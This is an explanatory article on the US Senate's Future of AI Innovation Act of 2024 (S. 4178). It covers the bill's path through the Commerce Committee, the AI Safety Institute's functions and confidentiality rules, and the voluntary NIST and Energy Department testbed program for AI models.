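# The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024 and its Senate Commerce Committee markup

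## The AI Safety Institute, the bill's sponsors and how a Senate bill moves

The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024 (S. 4178) was a US Senate bill led by Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, and Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana. Its central provision would have written the AI Safety Institute into law. The institute, a government body for testing AI models and drafting guidance on testing them, had existed since late 2023 without an act of Congress authorizing it. The Senate Commerce Committee, which Cantwell chaired, approved the bill with amendments on 31 July 2024, and she formally reported it to the full Senate on 18 December. The Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

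The rest of the bill covered research and industry: AI testing facilities at the national laboratories, prize competitions, the release of government data for training AI, and a coalition with allied countries on standards. When the bill appeared, lawyers at Covington wrote on the firm's blog, Inside Global Tech, that only a handful of AI proposals in that Congress focused on private innovation. Most dealt with regulation or the government's own use of AI.

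### NIST and its new institute

The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. NIST consists mostly of laboratories, whose scientists maintain the country's units of measurement, supply reference materials that other laboratories use to check their instruments, and publish technical guidance on subjects such as cybersecurity. It does not license products or fine companies. A firm that follows a NIST guideline usually does so because its customers expect it to, or because another agency has made it a condition of a contract.

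Technical standards in the United States come largely from private organizations, where companies, academics and officials negotiate until they agree on a text. These voluntary consensus standards are not legally binding unless a legislature or regulator adopts them. NIST contributes measurements and expertise to that process. S. 4178 kept to the same model. The Senate Commerce Committee's section-by-section summary, *The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024*, noted that the section on the institute gave NIST's director no enforcement authority beyond what already existed.

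On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions to federal agencies about AI. It required the Commerce Department to have NIST write guidelines for evaluating AI systems, including guidelines for red-teaming, which is structured testing in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. Two days later, the department announced that it would set up the AI Safety Institute at NIST to do this kind of work. The executive branch created the institute on its own, by reorganizing an agency it already ran.

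### What a statute would have added

The sponsors said that their bill "authorizes" the institute. In Congress, an authorization is a law that creates or empowers a body or program, while an appropriation is a law that lets an agency spend money from the Treasury, usually for a single year. The House adopted a formal rule separating the two in 1837 and the Senate did so in 1850, according to Saturno (2023), in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, a Congressional Research Service guide. In the 1830s, members had kept attaching contentious policy to spending bills, which made the bills late. An authorization doesn't provide money, so even if S. 4178 had become law, the institute would still have needed an appropriation to fund it.

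An agency needs some form of statutory authority for everything it does, as Saturno explains, but the authority can be broad. NIST already had a statute covering work on AI, under which it maintains its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. An institute inside NIST could operate under powers like these without an authorization of its own. An executive order is a weaker basis, because under House rules an order by itself does not count as authority for an appropriation. However, the requirement that appropriations be authorized is a rule of the two chambers, and Congress can choose to fund an unauthorized program anyway.

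The institute could exist without the bill, but it had no protection from the next administration. A commerce secretary can rename, redirect or close a body that an earlier secretary set up at discretion. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and later that year his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) linked the new name to the administration's move away from AI safety. Neither step required a vote in Congress. Under S. 4178 as introduced, NIST's head "shall establish" the institute, and Congress would have had to pass another law to remove that duty.

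Some powers can also come only from Congress. Federal law caps the number of "critical technical experts" whom NIST may hire under a special authority that lets it set their basic pay. The introduced bill would have raised the cap from 15 to 30 and extended the authority through 2035. Because the institute has to recruit people whom AI companies also want, this probably mattered more than an official title. An authorizing law also carries some weight with the members who write the spending bills. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process* describes such laws as the basis for operating a program and as guidance on how much to spend on it.

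### The sponsors and where the bill came from

Cantwell and Young introduced the bill with two other members of the Commerce Committee, John Hickenlooper, a Democrat from Colorado, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. The four gave different reasons for supporting it. In the committee's announcement, *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI*, Cantwell and Hickenlooper both named the AI Safety Institute. Young spoke of voluntary standards and an environment that encourages innovation while taking account of potential risks. Blackburn praised the bill for drawing on Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which is in her state, for requiring a search for regulatory barriers to AI, and for helping to find AI tools that detect fentanyl. Neither Republican mentioned the institute by name. Press statements are limited evidence, but these suggest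 that some sponsors supported the bill mainly for the parts that had little to do with safety testing.

More senators signed on to the bill over the summer. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, had joined by 29 July, when the Senate Commerce Committee published *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. Kyrsten Sinema, an independent from Arizona, had joined by 31 July. After the committee vote, LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US SB4178* (2024), still listed only these three and the four earlier sponsors. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was then majority leader, joined before 18 December, bringing the total to four Democrats, four Republicans and an independent.

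Schumer and Rounds had already worked with Young on AI before they joined him as sponsors of S. 4178. In 2023 Schumer convened a bipartisan group of senators to work out what Congress should do about AI, and in a floor speech printed in the Congressional Record he named its other members as Rounds, Young and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. Heinrich was the only member who did not sponsor the bill.

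Cantwell and Young had been working on AI legislation together since 2017, when they introduced the FUTURE of AI Act, which proposed a committee of outside experts to advise the government. Their bill never became law under its own name. Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which it passed inside a defense bill, though the Senate Commerce Committee credits the 2017 bill. S. 4178 draws on the advisory committee's recommendations. Its plan for research collaboration with other countries, for example, came from one of the advisory committee's reports.

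### From introduction to the end of a Congress

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 1 November 2023 | The Commerce Department announces the AI Safety Institute |
| 18 April 2024 | Four senators introduce S. 4178 |
| 31 July 2024 | The Commerce Committee amends the bill and votes to report it |
| 18 December 2024 | Cantwell reports the bill, and it goes on the Senate calendar |
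| 3 January 2025 | The 118th Congress ends and the bill lapses |
| 26 February 2026 | Senators introduce a successor, S. 3952 |

A senator introduces a bill by submitting it to the clerks on the Senate floor. The bill gets a number and goes to the committee that handles its main subject. Most bills stop there. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains that committees receive far more bills than they can take up, and that the chair decides which ones get attention. S. 4178 had an advantage at this stage because its lead sponsor was the chair.

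The next step is the markup, a normally public meeting where committee members propose and vote on amendments. A member may offer a substitute, which replaces the whole text of the bill. Sponsors often use one to bring in changes they have negotiated since introducing the bill, and the other members then amend the substitute instead of the original. The markup ends with a vote on whether to report the bill, which means recommending it to the full Senate.

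After that vote, the bill has been "ordered reported". It is "reported" only when the committee files it, which for S. 4178 took another 140 days. The action list in FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) shows that Cantwell filed it without a written report. Written reports are common and normally explain each provision, estimate its cost and record the committee's votes. Anyone who wants to know what the committee meant by a clause in S. 4178 therefore has no report to consult. The Congressional Record (2024) for 18 December shows that Cantwell filed five bills that day, four on AI and one on imported red snapper.

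A reported bill goes on the Senate's calendar, a list of measures that the chamber may take up. S. 4178 became number 725. Many bills on the list never reach the floor. The quick way to bring one up is by unanimous consent. A senator, often the majority leader, asks to take up the bill, and a single objection blocks the request. A "hold" is a senator's advance warning to the leader that an objection is coming. The slow way is a motion to proceed, which senators can debate without limit unless three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 members, vote to cut the debate short. The bill itself may then need a second vote of the same kind. Each round can take several days of the Senate's time.

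If the Senate had passed the bill, the House would still have had to pass identical text before it could go to the president. Both chambers must pass a bill within the same two-year Congress, and S. 4178 reached the calendar 16 days before the 118th Congress ended, with Christmas in between. Unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends, so supporters who want to try again must introduce a new bill and take it through committee from the start. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) is such a bill, and it went to the same committee under a new number.

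### Three texts with one number

"S. 4178" may refer to any of three texts. The introduced text is the bill as the four senators filed it on 18 April 2024. The Cantwell–Young substitute is the full replacement that the two lead sponsors brought to the July markup. The reported text, which Cantwell filed in December, is that substitute as amended by the committee. Several of the committee's amendments changed the bill's political character.

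The introduced text and the substitute differ even on who sets up the institute. The introduced text assigns the job to the Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, who runs NIST, with a deadline of one year. The substitute assigns it to "the Director". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, reviewed the substitute clause by clause. Its *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) points out that the provision leaves the title undefined. The title presumably referred to the director of NIST, but in the substitute's section on testing facilities, "Director" meant the head of the National Science Foundation, a different agency. A later round of editing could have fixed this small slip.

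The committee also changed its emphasis in describing the institute. In April, it said the institute would write benchmarks and documentation standards and help companies and consumers understand AI tools. By the day of the markup, the committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation* described the institute's work as measurement science, voluntary guidelines and "rigorous testing for advanced AI models and systems".

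The official print of the reported bill, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), is easy to misread. It lists all nine sponsors under the date of introduction, although not all of them introduced the bill in April. The full introduced text follows, struck through, and then the replacement in italics. Plain-text copies lose this formatting, so a reader who starts at the top can read many pages without realizing that the committee had voted to discard them. The Senate prints bills this way because a committee can only recommend changes. The replacement would have taken effect only if the full Senate had taken up S. 4178 and agreed to it.

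## What the bill would have the safety institute do

Section 101 of S. 4178 would have created the institute. The version that the four senators filed in April gave it 20 functions under three headings, and the version that reached the Senate calendar in December gave it seven. Cantwell and Young made the cuts themselves in their July substitute, which already had the seven functions and almost everything else in the final section 101. At the markup, the committee added only one subsection to the section, a bar on organizations controlled by certain foreign governments.

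| | Introduced text | Reported text |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline to set up the institute | One year after enactment | 90 days after enactment |
| Mission | Three parts | One part |
| Functions | 20 | Seven |
| Head of the institute | A director who reports to the head of NIST | Not specified |
| Gifts | Allowed, except from foreign governments | No provision |
| Companies' confidential information | No provision in section 101 | Exempt from public-records requests, with limits on who may see it |
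| Organizations under the control of certain foreign governments | No provision in section 101 | No access to the institute's resources |
| Reports to Congress on the consortium | One, within two years | One every year |
| New enforcement authority | None | None |
| Authorized funding for the institute | None | None |

### A unit of NIST without a named director

Section 101 of the bill as introduced was a free-standing provision. The version the committee reported would have amended the National Institute of Standards and Technology Act, adding a section 22B after section 22A, under which NIST maintains its AI Risk Management Framework. This would have made the safety institute one of the standing duties in NIST's governing law.

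This placement partly answers the complaint that the substitute never defined "the Director". Section 22B doesn't define "the Institute" either, but its phrase "the laboratories of the Institute" can only refer to NIST's. A court would probably have read both terms in light of the surrounding act and concluded that the job belonged to NIST's head.

The deadline for setting up the institute fell from one year to 90 days. Either was probably easy to meet, since the Commerce Department had announced the institute in November 2023, but the one-year deadline fit poorly with others in the bill. NIST had 180 days to form a consortium to support the institute, so the consortium could have existed for six months before the institute was set up. The institute's director also had to report to Congress on the progress of the institute, the testing programs and related research within a year of enactment,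 the same deadline as for setting up the institute. Under the 90-day deadline, the institute was due before both the consortium and the report.

The sponsors' April text would make the institute something close to a small agency, with a director appointed by the head of NIST. The director could hire as many full-time employees as he or she considers appropriate, sign contracts, make grants and accept gifts. While setting up the institute, NIST would have to coordinate with the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security and Defense, the National Science Foundation and the White House science office.

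Cantwell and Young removed all of this in July. The institute could presumably have used NIST's own staff and contracting powers, but the head of NIST would have decided how much it could use them.

The Future of Life Institute objected that the substitute did not specify who would lead the safety institute, which it thought could hinder decisions and coordination, especially in the first year. The drafters had deleted the paragraph that created the post of director, but they still seem to have expected one. Section 104 of the reported text mentions "the Director of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" in a list of officials who may not spend the Energy Department's money.

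Both texts also fixed the institute's name by law, with the words "shall be known as". If either had passed, Commerce Secretary Lutnick could not have changed the name without Congress, as he did in 2025. The bill's 2026 successor authorizes the institute under its new name, CAISI, according to the Office of Senator John Hickenlooper (2026).

### A narrower mission

The bill as introduced gave the institute three jobs. The institute would help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices for the robust assessment of artificial intelligence systems". It would give federal agencies technical help in adopting AI to improve government services. It would also write guidelines to promote voluntary standards, long-term advances in AI, and an industry in which companies of all sizes could succeed.

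Only the work on assessment remained. The sponsors added that the resulting best practices "may be contributed to or inform" the work of standards organizations, which is how NIST's guidance usually spreads.

The Future of Life Institute called this mission narrow compared with the one in a House bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which named reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety as goals. The Senate mission was narrower, but the parts deleted from it had little to do with safety. One would have made the safety institute a consultant to agencies that wanted to use AI, and much of the other was about helping the industry grow. Without them, the safety institute's whole stated purpose was to help others work out how to assess AI systems.

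### The seven functions

The first items on the reported list are assessing AI systems using "publicly available or voluntarily provided information" and developing best practices for building and using them. The main limit is the source of the information. The institute could have studied any model that the public can use or download, or whose developer agreed to provide access, but it could not have demanded an unreleased model or a company's internal test results.

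The April version had much the same limit, but it directed the institute to evaluate the "impacts" of AI systems and to write practices for their "safe" development and use. The reported text replaced "safe" with "reliable and secure". The terms overlap, but a system can be reliable and secure, doing exactly what its operator wants and resisting intruders, and still do a lot of harm if the operator wants it to.

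The institute would also support red-teaming, share best practices, and coordinate with allies on testbeds, which are facilities or mechanisms for rigorous, repeatable testing. The April version of the bill defined red-teaming as structured adversarial testing to identify "risks, flaws, and vulnerabilities", such as harmful outputs, undesirable behavior and misuse. The reported version's definition ends after "structured adversarial testing efforts of an artificial intelligence system" and omits what the testers are looking for.

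The Future of Life Institute objected to the verbs "supporting", "sharing" and "coordinating" in this part of the bill, because they might allow the safety institute to write about tests without running any. It wanted the safety institute to do its own red-teaming, because a government body could bring resources and expertise that companies are unlikely to have in-house.

The sponsors had dropped the clearest testing task in the April list, which was to work with other agencies and private organizations on "regular benchmarking and capability evaluations". But assessing AI systems remained a function, and it is hard to assess a model properly without testing it, so I don't read the verbs as ruling out testing.

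The reported text would have allowed the institute to run tests but would not have required any specific ones. Section 102 contained a separate program for voluntary testing of models.

The institute was to publish tools and guidance to help people who maintain the systems used to build AI models find and fix weaknesses. Between April and December, the sponsors extended this function from cybersecurity to physical security and named two particular dangers: data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data to change how a model behaves, and weaknesses that foreign adversaries could exploit. The function protects AI developers from attackers but offers the public little protection from a developer's own product, except where the damage would have come from a stolen or sabotaged model. The Future of Life Institute liked the provision, partly because smaller firms could use the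 published tools without spending much on security themselves.

Blue-teaming is the defensive counterpart of red-teaming. Specialists look for weaknesses in a working system and suggest fixes to an owner who wants an independent review. The April definition covered only network security. The reported definition dropped the word "network", so a review could presumably have covered weaknesses in the model as well as in the computers around it. The purpose of the institute's work with industry also changed, from addressing "risks and negative impacts" in the April text to addressing the "reliability" of AI systems in the reported text.

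The institute's work on synthetic content changed little between the April bill and the U.S. Senate's reported text. Synthetic content is text, audio, images or video that algorithms have generated or significantly altered. The institute was to develop tools and voluntary guidelines for detecting it, labeling it and tracing its origin. One method is watermarking, which embeds hard-to-remove information in a file. The April bill's definition of watermarking covered only the output of AI systems. The reported text adds "original content", so the guidelines could also have covered, for example, a camera that marks its photographs as genuine.

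The institute was also to coordinate or develop metrics and methods for testing AI systems, including by cataloging the ones that companies and academics already use and checking whether they work. Checking matters because a model may score well on a benchmark because it saw the questions in training, and the score is then little evidence of how it will do on new ones.

A separate subsection required NIST to support voluntary consensus standards for testing the components of AI systems, which it listed as computing infrastructure, training data, data for evaluating models, and trained models. The sponsors later added human-in-the-loop testing, in which people take part while the system runs. The Future of Life Institute preferred this detailed list to the House bill's more general language, but thought the House bill stated more directly who would lead the work.

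The last of the seven is to coordinate with counterpart institutions abroad to support "global interoperability" in research and testing. If countries test models in compatible ways, one government can use another's results, and a developer may not have to follow a different procedure in each market. The Future of Life Institute thought the name "AI Safety Institute" would help with this, because similar bodies in other countries use it.

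The cuts are less severe than they look because the wording that introduces the list also changed. The institute's functions "are as follows" in the April version but "include the following" in the reported text, and "include" in a statute normally introduces examples. The head of NIST could therefore have kept the institute working on subjects the sponsors had deleted, but the law would not have required it.

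### What the sponsors took out

The first function listed in the bill as introduced was measurement research on the safety, reliability, security, capabilities, privacy and interpretability of AI systems. Interpretability is how well people can understand why a model produces a given output. Measurement research finds ways to quantify these properties so that two laboratories testing the same model get comparable results. It is NIST's specialty, and the agency's laboratories could have continued it under their existing powers. The sponsors removed this function, the only one that mentioned measurement research, but the committee still described the institute's work as measurement science on the day of the markup.

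They also removed two functions concerning foundation models, which are models trained on broad data at scale that others can adapt to many tasks. These were to develop ways of finding vulnerabilities in the models and to evaluate their "potential effect in downstream systems, such as when retrained or fine-tuned". A flaw in a foundation model can spread to every product built on it, and further training can weaken the original developer's safeguards. An evaluation of the original model alone may miss both problems. The reported section 22B still defines "foundation model", although the term appears nowhere else in it.

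The reported text gave the institute a clear role in assessing AI systems but dropped all of its work on incidents. Under the April version, the institute would have developed tools and voluntary guidelines to help agencies "track incidents resulting in harm caused by artificial intelligence systems". It would also have coordinated the sharing of incident and vulnerability data with allies. Neither task would have required companies to report anything, but together they would have given agencies a common way to record incidents. Counts from different agencies mean little if each defines an incident differently.

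Several kinds of guidance went as well:

- voluntary guidelines on protecting privacy and other rights
- documentation standards for datasets and models, which the Senate Commerce Committee had advertised when the bill appeared
- additions to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI, and versions of the framework for particular sectors and uses
- a companion to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, covering generative AI and foundation models

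The loss is somewhat smaller than the fall from 20 functions to seven suggests. Three of the original entries covered running the institute and talking to companies and international organizations, which it would have done anyway. Others, such as the work on testing facilities, partly survived elsewhere in the bill.

In the reported section 101, the word "safety" appears only in the names of the institute and its consortium, and the word "risk" does not appear. The sponsors consistently replaced language about harm with language about security and technical performance. Cantwell filed the bill without a written report, so there is no official explanation for the change. The sponsors may have wanted to make the institute easier for skeptical members to accept, but the texts alone don't establish that.

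### Confidential information

Section 101 as introduced had no rules on how the institute should handle company secrets, but the reported text has three. They make sense because the institute depends on voluntary cooperation, and a company is unlikely to share details of an unreleased model if competitors or journalists can then obtain them.

The first rule concerns the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request records from a federal agency. That act lets agencies withhold material that another statute protects, and the bill would have protected any content that the company providing it "deemed confidential". The Freedom of Information Act already exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but the agency decides whether material qualifies, and a requester can challenge that decision in court. Under the bill, the company's own label would apparently have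 been enough. It is unclear from the text whether the protection would have covered the institute's own findings about a model or only the material the company handed over.

Another rule let only the company and the institute see the confidential content. The Future of Life Institute accepted the exemption from public disclosure but wanted a national security exception to this rule, so that the institute could pass information to agencies such as the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. If a company had shared confidential test data showing that its model could help someone build a weapon, the bill, read literally, would have barred the institute from showing that data to the Defense Department or even to NIST's other laboratories, although the institute had to coordinate its work with them.

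The House bill prohibited federal and state governments from using the information to regulate the company that provided it. The Future of Life Institute called this prohibition "highly risky". S. 4178 contained no such prohibition, but the practical difference may have been small for confidential material, since regulators can't act on information they aren't allowed to see.

NIST could also release "aggregated, deidentified information" to the public, other agencies and the companies that had contributed. The Future of Life Institute wanted the bill to specify that "deidentified" meant removing information about users. Otherwise, NIST might have felt obliged to remove the names and version numbers of models too. A report that several unnamed models had failed a security test would be of little use to someone deciding which model to buy.

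### The bar on foreign-controlled entities

The subsection the committee added at the markup would have denied the institute's resources to any entity under the "ownership, control, or influence" of the government of a "covered nation". The bill takes the term "covered nation" from a defense procurement law, which lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST was to work with other agencies on criteria for identifying such entities.

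Under the definition of control, a government controls an entity if it has the power to affect the entity's management in a way that could lead to unauthorized access to classified information or harm the performance of a contract that requires such access. This test suits defense contractors, but many AI companies and universities hold no classified information. On a literal reading, a foreign government could dominate one of them without triggering the bar. NIST's criteria might have closed this gap, but they would have had to stay within the definition.

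In another respect, the definition is very broad. The government must also exercise its power, but the Senate text counts power that it is "not currently exercising" but could. Influence over the election of a single board member may be enough. The bill also left "resources" undefined. The word most naturally covers testing, staff time and equipment, and was almost certainly not meant to cover guidelines that NIST publishes on its website.

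### The consortium

Both texts required NIST to form an Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium within 180 days of enactment. Its members would come from universities and research groups, federal laboratories, civil society, and companies of all sizes that develop, deploy or use AI. The reported text added "evaluators", which would have included organizations that test other people's models.

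Under the bill, the consortium would support the safety institute in carrying out its functions but have no vote on its work. NIST would have to consult the consortium at least once a quarter but would not have to follow its advice. The Future of Life Institute preferred the House bill on this point because the House version of the consortium would also evaluate its members' needs and recommend ways to fill gaps in the work.

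The introduced text required a single report to Congress on the members' contributions, within two years. The reported text required the first within one year and another every year after that. These would have been the only regular reports to Congress on the institute under section 101. The sponsors also narrowed a separate progress report to the testing programs in sections 102 and 103. Congress could have learned each year which companies had helped the institute but not much about what the institute had achieved.

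### Enforcement, special hires and money

Section 101 ends its account of the institute's powers with a rule of construction, an instruction to courts and officials on how to read the law. Under this rule, nothing in the section gives NIST's director "any enforcement authority that was not in effect on the day before" enactment. NIST would have kept its existing powers, but the institute could not have fined a company or blocked a release if the company refused to share a model or ignored the institute's guidelines.

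Other agencies could still have made the guidelines binding through their own rules or contracts. But the Future of Life Institute expected that relying on voluntary cooperation would limit what the Senate's institute or the House's center could achieve.

Section 302 of the reported text kept the April plan to let NIST fill 30 special expert positions instead of 15, until 30 December 2035. But the April text had put these provisions in section 101, which expressly allowed the institute's director to make such appointments. The reported text reserved none of the positions for the institute, so NIST could have used all 30 for other work.

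The limit of 30 applied only to special appointments, and NIST could have hired other people for the safety institute in the ordinary way if it had the money. The Future of Life Institute misread the figure as a limit on the safety institute's entire staff and called it extremely restrictive.

Neither version of section 101 authorized money for the institute, whereas the House bill authorized $10 million for its first year. Without a figure to guide the members who write spending bills, the institute would have had to compete for a share of NIST's general budget, and the law would have required it to exist without setting a minimum size.

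The April text would also have let the institute's director seek and accept gifts from public and private donors, under ethics rules that excluded gifts from foreign governments. Cantwell and Young deleted this power in July, which removed a conflict of interest, since AI companies could have donated to the body that assessed their models.

At the markup, the committee added a less direct way for private money to reach the institute. Section 303 would have set up a nonprofit Foundation for Standards and Metrology to raise private money and support NIST's work in general. The foundation could have transferred funds to NIST, and nothing would have prevented NIST from spending them on the institute. The Future of Life Institute warned that donors might gain influence this way, and wanted the bill to make clear that donations would supplement public funding.

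The only dollar amount in the reported text is for this foundation. From fiscal year 2025, NIST could have transferred between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year from its own budget to the foundation. Section 104 would also have required NIST to reimburse the Energy Department for any computing resources, testbeds or expertise that the department or its national laboratories provided, although the commerce secretary could apparently have waived the charge.

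## Testbeds and voluntary testing of AI models

Section 102 contained the bill's main testing program, which paired NIST with the Energy Department. Sections 103 to 105 covered the discovery of new materials with AI, payments between agencies, and a progress report to Congress.

### Who would have run the program

The bill as introduced put NIST in charge of a testbed program and gave its head 180 days to set it up "in coordination with" the energy secretary and the director of the National Science Foundation. The reported bill made NIST's head and the energy secretary joint leaders and gave them a year. The foundation's director still had only a coordinating role.

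Cantwell and Young had already introduced joint leadership in their July substitute. The Future of Life Institute counted three leaders and wanted one, such as the head of NIST. Two is the more accurate count, but the objection still holds because section 102 has no rule for settling disagreements between the two officials. They would have had to agree on the tests, the program for companies and the measures of success. The drafters avoided a deadlock in one place by letting either official add a new danger to the list of testing priorities.

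The reported bill no longer gave the safety institute a specific role in the program. The April text had NIST's head run the testing for companies "acting through the Director of the Institute", meaning the safety institute. In the reported section 102, "Institute" means NIST as a whole, and the safety institute isn't mentioned. NIST's head could still have assigned the testing to the safety institute, since assessing AI systems was one of its functions, but could also have chosen one of NIST's older laboratories.

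### What the national laboratories would contribute

Under section 102, the program could draw on the computing resources, testbeds and expertise of the Energy Department's national laboratories, other federal laboratories, the National Science Foundation and private companies. The Energy Department owns the national laboratories, but universities and contractors run most of them. Oak Ridge has some of the world's fastest computers, and scientists at Los Alamos designed the first nuclear weapons.

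The Office of Senator Luján's *TEST AI Act One Pager* (2023), written in support of a separate bill, argued for involving the Energy Department's laboratories. It credited NIST with strong experience in managing AI risk, but said the Energy Department had the strongest technical expertise in AI of any federal agency and was the only one with enough computing power to build and test advanced systems. Luján had a local interest in the argument because the Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories are in his state. Even so, NIST would have struggled to replace the laboratories' computers or security-cleared staff.

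Luján's bill was on the committee's agenda at the same meeting as S. 4178. In the recording that Forbes published, Cantwell said Luján's bill would formally authorize a pilot program on AI testbeds run by NIST and the Energy Department. The two bills overlapped a good deal. S. 4178 would have let the agencies use a program already running when the bill became law, so one program might have satisfied both.

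The introduced text required the agencies to use their partners' resources to test "the capabilities and limitations" of AI systems. The reported text made this optional, changing the requirement to "may", but kept the other six activities mandatory. The agencies could perhaps have technically complied by designing tests and leaving others to run them. But the program's stated purpose included conducting tests, and its leaders would have had trouble explaining to Congress why they hadn't run any.

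### What the tests would have covered

The agencies were to develop tests that were automated and reproducible as far as practicable. Automation helps because developers update their models often, and the results of a test that takes experts weeks to run may be out of date by the time they finish. A test is reproducible if another laboratory can run it on the same model and get much the same result. This is difficult because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

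The agencies also had to estimate how much computing power tests need, look for ways to reduce it and, where practicable, design tests of high, medium and low intensity. The April text had only told them to "consider" developing tests at different levels. A low-intensity test might ask a model a few hundred fixed questions, while a high-intensity one might give it access to a simulated company network for days and repeat the exercise many times. A small developer could probably afford only the low-intensity test.

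The program had to give priority to these security concerns:

- AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks on their own
- cybersecurity weaknesses in AI software "and beyond"
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and threats to critical infrastructure and energy security
- any other capabilities that either agency thought necessary

If necessary, the agencies could set up classified testbeds for this work at the national laboratories or use existing ones. To judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon would work, a tester has to know the correct answer, which is secret. The questions may be secret too, because they can reveal which steps are hard. Most AI companies could not write such a test themselves.

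The introduced text directed the agencies to look for scenarios in which someone could deploy an AI system "in a way that poses security risks". The reported text directed them to identify "security vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence systems". A vulnerability is normally a weakness that an attacker can exploit, so the term is an awkward fit for a model that is dangerous because it can plan a cyberattack. The list of priorities still included such capabilities, so the program would have covered both kinds of danger.

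Both texts mentioned models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The April text covered all such models, while the reported text singled out those that could help create a pandemic or a biological weapon. Questions in English are of little use for testing a model that reads and writes genetic sequences, but the agencies only had to "take under consideration" whether their tests applied to these models. They had no duty to develop a new test if none did.

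The reported text also made it an aim of the program to encourage "a third-party ecosystem", presumably of independent testers. But it removed "third-party evaluators" from the list of groups the agencies were to consult. The agencies could still have consulted them as part of industry or civil society.

### The voluntary program for foundation models

Within the wider program, the agencies had to give vendors of foundation models an opportunity to test them voluntarily. The introduced text listed seven tasks for this part, all tied to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework:

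1. research and regular testing to improve and benchmark the models' accuracy, efficacy and bias
2. research on their capabilities, limitations and unexpected behaviors
3. evaluation of scenarios in which they could pose risks
4. reference use cases, with performance criteria for each
5. help for developers and deployers in checking for risks, incidents and vulnerabilities in those uses
6. public evaluations, possibly with prizes
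7. reports for a general audience, where NIST and the Energy Department considered them appropriate

The reported text dropped the list and the link to the framework. It kept only the instruction to cover a range of inputs and outputs, including text, images, audio, video and software code. The agencies could still have done much of that work, but a company deciding whether to take part would have known little about what the testing would involve.

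The reference use cases are probably the biggest loss. A model may be accurate enough to summarize news articles but not nearly accurate enough to summarize medical records. A standard for each use would have shown this difference, which a single accuracy score hides.

The reported text also opened the program to vendors of "virtual agents and robots that incorporate foundation models". A virtual agent is software that uses a model to carry out tasks, such as browsing the web or running other programs. Its safety depends partly on what it can access, so the same model is more dangerous when it can use a bank account. But read literally, the clause offered these vendors a chance to test only the "foundation models", not the rest of the robot or agent. The agencies could have tested the complete product under the wider program, which covered AI systems in general.

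Many of these vendors build on another company's model. A robot maker could apparently have submitted such a model without its developer's consent. The confidentiality rules protected only the company that provided the material. In practice, the license between the two companies would probably have determined what the robot maker could do.

The Future of Life Institute warned that few companies might take part in a voluntary program. However, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the safety institute test their models without any statute, so some developers saw a benefit. Their agreement is weak evidence that companies with more to hide would also volunteer.

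### A worked example: one company's model

Suppose the reported text had become law. A company has trained a model that writes software and wants to know, before releasing it, whether it could break into computer networks unaided.

The company could request a test but would not have to. It could also refuse to disclose any information, including trade secrets, confidential business information and privileged material such as legal advice. For example, it could let testers send questions to the model without giving them the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), its training data or the company's own test results. The agencies could presumably decline to run a test on those terms. At the markup, Cantwell said that the bill placed no new requirements on companies, which was true of this program.

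The testers might want to check whether the model could help with biological or nuclear weapons as well as network attacks. The reported text listed no tests for this program, so the company and the agencies would have to agree on them. If the testers found that the model could break into networks, the company would not have to fix it, warn anyone or delay the release.

Anything the company marked as confidential would be exempt from public-records requests, and only the company and NIST could see it. The two agencies could publish "aggregated, deidentified information", for example that four of the six models tested could carry out a certain kind of attack. If only one company had taken part, they would have nothing to aggregate. The agencies could perhaps publish the testers' own findings with the model's name, if those findings did not count as the company's confidential content.

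Under the April text, NIST and the Energy Department could have published a report on the tests for a general audience, and section 102 did not restrict who could see the company's files. The public would probably have learned more from each test, but companies would have had less reason to volunteer.

### A confidentiality rule that omits the Energy Department

The reported text allows only "the contributing private sector person and the Institute" (NIST) to access confidential content. It omits the Energy Department, which jointly runs the program and whose laboratories may do the testing. On a literal reading, NIST could ask scientists at Oak Ridge to test a model but could not show them the company's confidential documentation. The problem is worst for classified tests, because NIST could not easily have its own staff do them instead.

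The omission was probably a mistake. The rule closely follows the one in section 101, where only the safety institute has access, and the drafters seem to have copied it into a program led by two agencies. The bill's next paragraph lets both agencies release aggregated information, which makes little sense if the Energy Department can't see the material. A court might therefore have read the rule broadly enough to give the department access. But "limited to" is clear, and the section defines "Institute". Government lawyers would probably have been cautious, since a federal employee who discloses trade secrets without authority can face criminal charges.

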